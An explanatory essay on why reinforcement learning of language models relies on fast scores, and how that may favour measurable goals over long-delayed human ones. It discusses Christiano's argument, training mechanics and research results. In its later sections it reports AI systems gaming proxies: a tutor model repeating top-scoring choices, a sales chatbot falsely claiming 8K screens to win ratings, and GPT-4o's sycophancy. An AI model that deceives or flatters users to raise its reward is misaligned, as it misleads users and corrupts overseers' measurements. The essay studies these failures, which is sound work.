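# Short feedback loops in AI training and long-delayed goals in human lives

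## The argument and the four time spans it involves

Machine learning improves a computer program by trying it out, scoring the result and adjusting the program, many thousands of times. In the systems that now write text and software, one cycle usually takes minutes or hours. Much of what people care about takes far longer. Parents spend about twenty years raising a child before they see what kind of adult they have raised. A scientist can spend a decade on a question that turns out to be fruitless, and the founders of a university work partly for students who will be born after the founders die.

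Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, fear that AI will become very good at goals that someone can check quickly and easily, and that goals whose results take years to appear will be neglected. Their argument has several steps, any of which could be wrong, and "long-term" means different things at different steps. Following the argument requires some knowledge of how companies train language models.

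### How a language model learns from scores

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, using billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The correct answer is always available because it is the text that comes next in the document.

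Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, the training process scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each bounded attempt is an *episode*, and the score computed after it ends is the *reward*. In the setup that *ReLaX* (2025) describes for training models to reason, an episode is a chain of tokens up to a fixed maximum length, which a checking program then marks.

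Rewards come from two main sources, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025). One is a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The other is a rule that compares the output with a known answer. Such rules now dominate the training of reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They usually give an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else. The hope is that the model also learns the intermediate steps, as Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*.

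Developers of the most advanced models publish little about how they do this, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published a good deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the figures for one complete run. The model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding and logic, and DeepSeek used a rule to mark every attempt. Each update of the model used 32 questions, or 512 attempts. The run made 10,400 updates in about 198 hours, or one every 69 seconds. DeepSeek generated the attempts in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 updates, so a new round began roughly every 18 minutes. The model's accuracy on a hard American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

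To weight each attempt in a group of 16, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore R1-Zero's separate reward for correct formatting, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, which makes the model more likely to write answers like the four right ones. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the method, along with the fact that every step in an attempt gets the same weight, whether it was useful or pointless.

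Nobody has a rule for scoring helpfulness, so DeepSeek used a *proxy*, a quantity that developers score in place of what they want. An earlier DeepSeek model compared pairs of answers, and the company trained a reward model on 66,000 of these pairs. The reward model's score stood in for the earlier model's preference, which stood in for a person's preference, which stood in for real help. When DeepSeek trained against this score for too long, the score kept rising while the trained model's performance in programming contests fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

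### Four spans of time

*Episode length* is how long one attempt runs. *Feedback delay* is the calendar time between an action and the score that reflects its result. The two can differ. A search for a mathematical proof may take days, but a proof-checking program confirms the finished proof in seconds. A long episode still adds some delay, because under an outcome reward the first move gets no score until the search ends. Feedback can also be slow when the episode is short. An AI can write "take the job in Leeds" in a second or two, but it may be ten years before anyone can tell whether that was good advice. A developer who wants to train on that sentence next week has to score something else, perhaps whether the reader liked it.

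*Task horizon* is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements. Human time serves here as a measure of difficulty, and the model itself may need far less time. Suppose a model repairs a program in a twenty-minute episode, and the tests take another minute. If the same repair would take an engineer eight hours, it counts as an eight-hour task.

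*Goal horizon* is the length of time between an agent's action and the outcome the action is meant to bring about. The engineer's repair has a short goal horizon if the only goal is to pass the tests. A forester who spends an afternoon deciding where to plant oaks has a task that takes a few hours and a goal a century away. A model might write an equally good plan in a minute, and experts might give it full marks that evening, without anything in the model's training having depended on how an oak grew.

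Of the four time spans, task horizon and goal horizon are the easiest to confuse, because the field uses the same word for both. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that by the middle of 2026, evaluations of new flagship models had shifted their focus from single questions to agentic, long-horizon tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. "Long-horizon" here refers to the length of the task, and a model that can finish a two-day project may have no goal beyond finishing it.

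### What Christiano argued in 2019

The argument about measurable goals goes back to Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In its opening example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or can build a predictive model of Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to the vote. Both methods suit, in Christiano's words, "any goal that can be easily measured over short time periods". When the goal is instead to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants, no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. The helper has to understand why a piece of help would lead to a good outcome, and cannot get that understanding by trial and error.

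Christiano then gives five pairs of goals that resemble each other and differ in how easily anyone can measure them.

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them figure out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
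| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

Institutions already drift toward the left-hand column, with or without AI. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. This helps most when there is a way to score each attempt. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) restates the claim as a comparison: easy goals are easier than hard ones for everybody to optimise, but the difference is much larger for machine-learning models than for people and their institutions.

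In the rest of the story, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue proxies. The proxies work well for a while but then diverge from what people wanted, so that a police force, for instance, ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Sam Clarke stresses in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) that the story assumes nobody has found a satisfactory technical way to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend.

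Delay and difficulty of measurement are separate problems, and Christiano's pairs mostly concern measurement. Reported crime and actual crime, for example, can cover the same twelve months. Whether a patient is alive after ten years is easy to measure once the time has passed, while whether Bob has understood the question in front of him is hard to measure even at the time. The 2019 post does not separate the two problems and gives little account of how a system trained over short periods would behave over long ones. Christiano later conceded this in the discussion under Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), a critique by another alignment researcher, calling the move from short to long feedback loops "the key point" and saying that the original post had glossed over it. Christiano also doubted that a system would learn to pursue what nobody can measure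 just by learning to work over longer periods.

### The premises, and what would count against them

Applied to delayed goals, the argument has five steps:

1. Training needs scores that arrive early, because waiting for them is costly.
2. Early scores favour measurable objectives, meaning goals whose achievement someone can score cheaply and consistently.
3. People have other ways to hold on to goals whose results come late.
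4. So training pushes AI harder toward the measurable than ordinary life pushes people.
5. So delayed human goals lose ground as AI does more of the work.

The need for early scores depends on how expensive it is to wait for later ones, which can change. A competitive model trained on results that took months to arrive would be evidence against that need, as would a good stock of old results, which require no further waiting. In the exchange with Ngo, Christiano thought it quite realistic to collect ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans. Christiano put the odds at close to even that consequences over usefully long periods would prove far too expensive for training. Engineering also affects the expense. *MOLT* (2026) describes asynchronous training software that lets the model keep updating while slower attempts are still running, and reports training 2.40 times as fast as with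 the synchronous version.

The link between early scores and measurable objectives would break if training on quick scores taught a model to do something nobody can score quickly. Ngo expects this to happen with sufficiently general systems. People do well on new tasks after very few examples and can follow even vague instructions, and Ngo argues that the more general an AI is, the easier it becomes to train it toward vague targets. One could test this directly by rewarding a model only on goals that are easy to score and checking whether it improves as much on matching goals that are harder to score.

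The premise that people have their own ways of holding delayed goals could be wrong, even though it seems obvious. People too may be motivated by short-term rewards, such as a child's laugh or monthly pay, with the distant result as a by-product. The premise could also be true but do little to support the argument, because training might be able to copy the human way of holding such goals. Christiano remarks that people want children even in unfamiliar situations and care about very long-term legacies, and that these desires look like generalisations of evolutionary fitness. If selection for offspring could produce a concern for the distant future, selection by reward might do so too.

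The comparison between AI and people depends on how models apply what they learned in training to new tasks. Ngo expects developers to train reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then use the systems on slow ones, and he sees little reason for a strong bias toward the measurable to persist. Christiano grants that a good transfer is possible, but says the model may have learned to do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly, rather than to follow the instructions as Ngo hopes. The two can look alike on short training tasks.

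Evidence could in principle distinguish between them. Ngo separates measurements that are practical to use in training from more demanding ones that people can make once a system is in use, such as a long study of its effects. If a model trained only on the first kind still did well on the second, that would be evidence against the stronger push. Christiano replies that developers will also use the more demanding measurements to select models, and that success over one year does not guarantee success over a hundred.

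Even a lopsided AI might leave delayed goals no worse off if people notice when a proxy has gone wrong. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* recalls the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving many optimisation problems in the late 1940s and used it to plan his own meals. The computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds he relied on common sense instead. Firms that use bad proxies may also lose out to competitors. Ngo points out that a firm that optimises for keeping customers this month loses them over the years. As a counterexample, Clarke describes a police chief who can see that a crime statistic is misleading but keeps trying to improve it, because a worse figure would hurt the chief's career.

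"Losing ground" also needs a fixed meaning before anyone can test the claim. Christiano uses it to mean losing relative influence. The claim would hold even if AI helped every parent and every laboratory, as long as it helped the pursuit of quick, countable goals much more. Ngo thinks a relative loss is not enough to justify alarm and asks for reasons to believe that the harms outweigh the benefits.

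## Why training rewards have to arrive early

The first premise, that training needs early scores, holds partly because later scores leave time for fewer updates. Suppose a developer has ninety days to train a model by reinforcement learning. Each update adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the adjusted model produces the next batch of attempts. The training algorithm can't make another update until the scores for that batch arrive.

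If every update waits for its own scores, the number of updates is at most the length of the run divided by the feedback delay. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made an update every 69 seconds, so its 10,400 updates took about eight days. With longer delays, the same number of updates would have taken much longer.

| Feedback delay | Most updates in a row in 90 days | Time needed for 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
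| Ten minutes | 12,960 | 72 days |
| One day | 90 | 28 years |
| One month | 3 | about 850 years |
| Five years | 0 | 52,000 years |

Adding chips does little to make up for late rewards. A developer can run a million copies of the model side by side, and the extra attempts make each correction more accurate. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts cut it to a tenth. But all the copies are the same version of the model, and the correction is reliable only close to that version, so the algorithm has to take a small step and then collect new attempts. The updated model makes different mistakes, including some that the earlier version could not have got far enough to make.

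### Updating without the wait

Asynchronous training avoids some of the waiting by continuing to update the model while slower attempts finish. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has become the standard way to train language models at scale. The drawback, called staleness, is that each score describes an older version of the model than the one being updated.

A single batch can mix attempts from several earlier versions of the model, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training gets harder and less efficient as those versions fall further behind the current one. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) limited how many updates old an attempt could be and found that raising the limit slowed early learning. Long attempts are affected most, because the model may be updated several times before they finish. Methods that compare a group of attempts at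 the same question add a further wait, because a finished attempt can't be used until the slowest in its group is done. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids that wait by using only one attempt per question.

A standard correction for stale data weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. The weight of a whole attempt is the product of these ratios. If the current model is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the attempt's weight is about 21,000, and a few such attempts can outweigh the rest of the batch. Practical methods therefore limit the ratios or apply them only over short stretches, which keeps the weights from growing too large but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

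*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much staleness is possible before training fails. The experiments refreshed the version that makes the attempts only once every S updates, and varied both S and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The largest learning rate that avoided collapse, a sudden and severe drop in reward, fell roughly in proportion to 1/S, so doubling the interval roughly halved it. This means the model could safely move only about a fixed distance between refreshes, however many updates it went through. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a long stretch of rising reward did not prove that a run was stable. The main experiments used small models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and left out the corrections that developers normally add.

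Training can tolerate older data if the method corrects for its age. Zhao and colleagues' method stayed stable with data 50 updates old and ran 2.46 times as fast per step as training that waits for fresh data. Fifty updates take just under an hour at R1-Zero's pace.

A five-year delay in rewards would severely limit training, even if the developer were willing to keep a run going for decades. In the first five years there would be no scores, and so no updates. In the next five, scores might come in every minute, but all of them would describe the model as it was before training began. The developer would have to wait ten years to see how the first change had worked out. Asynchronous software keeps the chips busy, but the number of times training can use the results of earlier changes still depends on the run's length divided by the delay.

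### Rare successes and small amounts of information

Long tasks are a problem even when the score arrives as soon as they end. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the attempt, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It completes a 200-step task about 0.0035% of the time, or once in 28,500 attempts.

With R1-Zero's setup of 16 attempts at each question, nearly every group of attempts at the 20-step task would contain at least one success to compare with the failures. On the 200-step task, only about one group in 1,800 would, and the model would learn nothing from the rest because every attempt in them would fail. To succeed at 200 steps as often as it does at 20, the model would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The problem is less severe in real tasks, because an agent that notices a mistake can often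 go back and fix it, and developers can begin with shorter tasks and work up.

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information on average, however long the attempt took. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score carries an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This equals 1 when p is one half and shrinks as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. The 20-step task above yields 0.94 bits per attempt, while the 200-step task yields about 0.0006 bits for ten times the work.

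The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pre-training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, each token of text is a correct answer to learn from. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but late in training the model can already guess most of what comes next, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, the model may generate over 10,000 tokens before it gets its one bit. For agent tasks at the edge of what models could do in 2025, Ord guesses that the number is more than a million. That makes the most a model could learn per unit of computation roughly a million times smaller than in pre-training. Ord also quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who points out that progress would be slow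 if a model trained on month-long projects learned only one bit per month.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less under either method. He also notes that scores for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. R1-Zero's training suggests how much this difference in value matters. The run used about 5.3 million marked attempts, so the marks for correctness carried at most 5.3 million bits, around two-thirds of a megabyte. That was enough to raise the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition about fivefold, presumably because pre-training had already supplied most of the knowledge.

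Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth, with less of the breadth that came from pre-training. A follow-up paper, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that developers need about 10,000 times as much computation in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when the model is in use. The research group Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), finds the framing useful but calls the data behind the estimate thin.

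These problems come from long episodes, so a short episode with a late score avoids them. A model needs only a few tokens to write "take the job in Leeds", and a verdict on that advice could provide up to one bit of information, which is a lot for so little computation. But the verdict takes ten years to arrive, and it is then hard to work out how much the advice contributed to the result.

### Which action earned the score

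The credit assignment problem is working out which of many actions led to a result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group method that DeepSeek used, does little to solve it, because it gives every action in an attempt the same weight. If an attempt of 200 actions succeeds, GRPO reinforces a useless search in the middle as much as the insight that solved the problem, and it discourages an insight in a failed attempt as much as the blunder that came after it.

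Over enough attempts these errors average out, because good actions turn up more often in successes than in failures. The smaller an action's effect, the more attempts this takes. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, about 200 attempts with it and 200 without will make the difference in success rates twice as large as its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. If the action only raises the chance from 50% to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each. Most actions in a long task have small effects like this.

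*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why GRPO works less well as tasks get longer. GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of attempts as a baseline. This estimates how likely the model was to succeed, so that only results better than expected count as good. But GRPO makes this estimate only for the start of the task. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a question, and a bad search then cuts the chance to 5%. The right baseline is now 0.05, but GRPO still uses 0.25. The extra noise grows with the square of the gap between the two, so in this case GRPO does worse than it would with no baseline. In an experiment with multi-turn search, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap could become severe as they allowed more turns. They also report that GRPO is stable on short interactions but becomes unstable on longer ones, often with a sudden collapse in reward.

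An older method, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point in an attempt. According to Jiang and colleagues, this makes training steadier but slower, since the critic has to be trained before its estimates are useful. A critic trained on old attempts is also biased toward how the old model behaved, which is why Zhao and colleagues designed their correction.

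### Discounting, and the end of the episode

Many reinforcement-learning systems are designed to give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers often call the effective horizon. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

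Discounting reduces noise, because the further off a reward is, the more it depends on other things that happen in between. It also makes the system short-sighted, and how short-sighted depends on how long each step lasts. If each step takes a minute, an effective horizon of 100 steps is less than two hours. To extend that horizon to the twenty years it takes to bring up a child, a developer would have to set the discount factor γ to about 0.9999999.

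Language model training mostly doesn't discount later rewards. Jiang and colleagues note that when a checkable result provides the reward, developers typically set γ to 1, so a reward at the end of the episode counts in full for the first action. But the sum stops when the episode ends, so anything that happens afterwards has zero weight. If a coding model's repair passes the tests and the episode ends there, the reward is the same whether the program then runs for ten years or breaks the following week.

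Consequences that arrive after the episode add nothing to the reward, so training neither rewards nor penalises a model for caring about them, as long as its behaviour within the episode earns the same score. Later consequences can shape the model only if someone notices them and feeds them back into training before the last update.

### Does the need for many scores rule out long-term goals?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, distinguish work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, from the strategy of a company or country, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. They argue that training on vast amounts of data suits the first kind of work much better, and that AI will have its main advantage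 there.

In the discussion below the essay, Barak put the point to Christiano more sharply, asking whether current methods were "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". Barak roughly estimated that training takes one step per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need 100 billion evaluations. Nobody can evaluate that many long interactions, so developers have to score something short and bounded.

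Christiano agreed that the need for so many scores would hold AI systems back at complex skills that can *only* be judged over long periods. But he did not think this was a strong argument against AI systems having long-term goals or showing simple kinds of long-term behaviour. Language models are trained to predict the next word but still learn a good deal about how the world changes over years. A capable system with that knowledge could learn to pursue a distant goal after a little further training, or might come to do so without anyone intending it.

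The DeepSeek run supports Christiano's view on the amount of further training. R1-Zero has hundreds of billions of parameters, yet 5.3 million scored attempts changed its behaviour a great deal. Barak's estimate fits pre-training, where scores are very easy to obtain, much better than it fits the reinforcement learning that follows. The run is weaker evidence about goals, because R1-Zero learned to solve short problems with answers that a rule could check.

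Christiano described a fairly common view that training gets more expensive roughly in proportion to the length of the task, which would leave AI relatively bad at long tasks. He also gave reasons to doubt this, one being that almost every long task may offer plenty of early feedback to those who know what to look for. In an example from Barak and Edelman's own essay, a bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. Humans are also worse at long tasks, so AI may be at no special disadvantage. And much of what looks like long-term thinking may be short bursts of ordinary reasoning about the distant future. Christiano thought this was true of most planning, but was less sure about forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which might need practice over long periods.

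Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether Barak was predicting that AIs in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods, and offered to bet on it. Barak made a narrower prediction, that an AI working for long periods would be made of parts that each made visible progress in the short term, much as a self-driving car gets from New York to Los Angeles through many short trips. Developers would not train the car by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. Kokotajlo replied that perhaps they agreed, though he expected at least some training on the final result.

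Barak said in another comment that the longer the horizon, the more "tricks" developers need to make training on final results work. The 2026 papers on stale data, drifting baselines and biased critics offer good examples. They also show that such tricks can be quite effective, at least when the score arrives within hours.

### Learning from old results

A developer who cannot wait ten years for a result can use records of past decisions and their outcomes, which hospitals, courts, companies and long-running studies already hold. With enough of these records, a model could train in an afternoon on consequences that took decades to unfold. This is why Christiano's ten thousand one-year plans count against the premise that training needs early scores.

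However, the records describe what other people did. For example, a model could learn from 10,000 career decisions made in 2006, each with a note of how things stood in 2016, to predict how such decisions turn out. But if it suggests a course that nobody in the records took, there is no result to score it with, and this will happen more often as training changes the model. This is the same staleness problem, but here the data is never refreshed. The developer can train a second model to estimate the missing results, but must then rely on its guesses.

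People who make different choices may also differ in other ways. If those who moved to Leeds did better than those who stayed at home, the job may be the cause, or ambitious people may have been more willing to move. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but its results would take ten years. Twenty-year results also describe decisions made twenty years ago, so a parent who wants advice about a child's phone will learn little from families who had no smartphones.

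Some goals have too few past cases to learn from. Detecting an effect of one percentage point takes about 40,000 records, and far fewer universities than that have founding decisions anyone could compare. Barak and Edelman argue that distant outcomes may also be nearly unpredictable, because many real systems are chaotic and, beyond some point, even a very able forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy disputed this in the discussion of their essay, arguing that slow processes such as economic growth and technological development can follow a steady course even when the events within them look random, and that a planner can start from those processes and work back to what to do now. If Kosoy is right, a model could learn something about the long run from old records, though more about the growth of a country than about the life of one person in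 it.

The records are also limited to what somebody thought to write down. Hospital records show which patients were alive ten years after an operation, and tax records show what they earned, but very few people have kept a usable record of whether a childhood was happy or a piece of advice was wise.

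## How early scoring favours measurable objectives

A childhood's happiness would be hard to score even if the result came without delay. Delay and difficulty of measurement are separate problems, so a goal can have either, both or neither.

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Whether a program passes its unit tests | Whether an argument is good |
| Slow | Whether a patient is alive after ten years | Whether a child had a good upbringing |

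A unit test is a short program that runs one part of a larger program and checks the output. It takes seconds, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, so a developer can use it to grade millions of attempts. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests and known answers in training. But these cover only a limited subset of realistic language tasks, according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), and for other tasks developers fall back on people's preferences.

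A reader can finish a short argument in five minutes and judge it right away, but careful readers disagree, and good prose can persuade many of them to accept a bad argument. In place of readers' judgments, developers usually use a reward model's prediction of which answer people would prefer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a newer substitute, in which a model simulates a user and its inferred satisfaction becomes the reward. Its ratings matched those of real users more closely than the ratings of a model that was only instructed to act like a user. But the developer is still rewarding satisfaction, and a bad argument can satisfy a reader.

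The only problem with measuring ten-year survival is the wait. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI alignment, gives leaded petrol as a historical example of slow results. It made engines run more smoothly at once, but its harm to people did not show up in the laboratory and appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

Instead of waiting for a slow outcome, developers can use old records, an early sign that tends to go with the outcome, or a simulation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) used simulated businesses to train a language model. Software replays a business's history up to a chosen morning, then runs four continuations in which the model can act differently but faces the same random events. Differences in the eventual return therefore come from the model's decisions. These differences are known as soon as the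 simulation ends, but a patient's next ten years would be much harder to simulate.

The results of advice on raising a child take years to appear and are hard to measure. A developer might therefore ask parents whether the advice was helpful, or ask another model whether it agrees with what experts recommend. The parents' rating is then a proxy for how the child turns out. Even a developer who waited for the child to grow up would need a proxy, because no agreed number describes that outcome.

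Each of these substitutes gives training a score before the next update. How well training serves the real goal depends on how closely the score tracks that goal and how strongly training optimizes the score.

### Picking the best of many by an early score

Suppose a developer generates n candidate answers, scores each one straight away and keeps the one with the highest score. Let S be the early score and L the later benefit to the user, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Assume S and L are jointly normal, so a scatter plot of the candidates forms an oval cloud. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely they go together, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for no relation to −1 for perfect opposition.

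Under these assumptions, a candidate with an early score of s has an expected later benefit of ρs. The winner's expected later benefit is therefore ρ times the expected highest score among n candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the highest score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected later benefit is then 0.97 standard deviations above the mean if ρ is 0.3, and 0.97 below it if ρ is −0.3.

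| Candidates | Gain in S | Change in L if ρ = 0.9 | Change in L if ρ = 0.3 | Change in L if ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 1.46 | −1.46 |

An early score with a correlation of 0.3 is still worth using, but it is inefficient. With 1,000 candidates, the top scorer has about a one-in-six chance of benefiting users less than the average candidate. A developer who could see the later benefit of four candidates and kept the best would gain 1.03 standard deviations, which is more than the early score achieves with 1,000.

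We can treat ρ = 0.9 as a goal that is easy to measure and ρ = 0.3 as one that is hard to measure. The gap between them grows from 0.92 standard deviations with ten candidates to 2.92 with a million. This fits Christiano's claim that more search helps both kinds of goal but helps the measurable kind more. More search would make results on the hard-to-measure goal worse in absolute terms only if ρ were negative, a stronger claim that needs its own evidence.

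### How training can change the correlation

The calculation assumes that the straight-line relation between S and L holds even for the highest scores, which may not be true. Extra length might make an answer more useful up to a page and less useful after that, and the top-scoring candidate out of a million is likely to be extreme in some way. The calculation also assumes that all the candidates exist before anyone picks one, whereas in training each update changes the next batch of candidates.

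Suppose an answer's early score is the real help it gives plus the flattery it contains, while its later benefit is the help minus the flattery. If help and flattery vary independently, with variances H and F, then

ρ = (H − F) / (H + F).

When the standard deviation of flattery is half that of help, the correlation ρ is 0.6. If the model learns new ways to flatter during training until the two vary equally, ρ falls to 0, and if flattery varies twice as much as help, ρ is −0.6, all under the same scoring rule. So a correlation that a developer measures before training may not hold afterwards, much as a sales figure can stop reflecting good service once bonuses depend on it.

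In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) found that a score rose while the quality it was meant to measure fell. They built an index of how well an AI tutor adapts to a learner. The tutor plans five activities and makes five choices for each, such as how much support to give, and the index averages the marks for all 25 choices. They then fine-tuned a model to correct the plans with the lowest marks, and 31 trained educators rated the plans from before and after without knowing which was which. The index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, on a scale from −1 to +1, while the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

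The index marked each choice separately, so a tutor could get the highest score by repeating the best choice in all five activities. The fine-tuned model did this in every case. The educators noticed the repetition, which is a fault because a learner making progress needs something different by the fifth activity. They could see it as soon as they read the plans, so this is evidence about measurement, not delay.

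### Evidence from training

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings that an evaluator gives after seeing simulated consequences. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers shopping for products such as televisions. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

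In one version of the training, the evaluator rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the evaluator first learned what happened next, for example whether the new television had the 8K screen the customer needed. A language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings.

One chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. In one conversation, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. The version trained with hindsight had a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a higher true utility, +0.18.

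Liang and colleagues then tested another pair of chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
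| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to return or keep the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal immediate ratings, with the worse one slightly ahead. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other. One would expect this if training on immediate ratings had weakened ρ, although the human study included no untrained chatbot for comparison.

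Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise expectations by lying. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so a false promise can't improve it. This independence matters more than the simulator's accuracy. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, the true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

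The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a rating can change what training produces. But the consequence arrived within minutes, and anyone could check it against a list of features. Liang and colleagues say that outcomes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. They also prove that stopping a simulation after N steps causes an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference in total reward, where γ is the discount factor. But a simulation of only the first month would leave out nearly all of a consequence that takes ten years.

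Training an AI tutor raises a similar problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) explains that when each reply gets its own score, a tutor scores lower for asking a question whose value becomes clear only several turns later. To avoid this, an earlier system, TutorRL, rewarded the tutor for how well a simulated student did afterwards. But the student had to solve the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the easiest way to raise the reward was to give away the answer, and TutorRL's developers had to add a penalty for doing that. Although the reward came later than a per-reply score, it was still a poor measure of learning.

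OpenAI ran into trouble with early scores when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

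Early scores also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had measured this, and the company relied on the measured results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

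Both statements are OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the clicks may have contributed less than the statements suggest. It also noticed the problem within three days and began to restore the old version on the fourth. A model whose advice did harm only after several years could have passed the same checks, and OpenAI would have seen no sign of trouble that weekend.

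### What happens to users later

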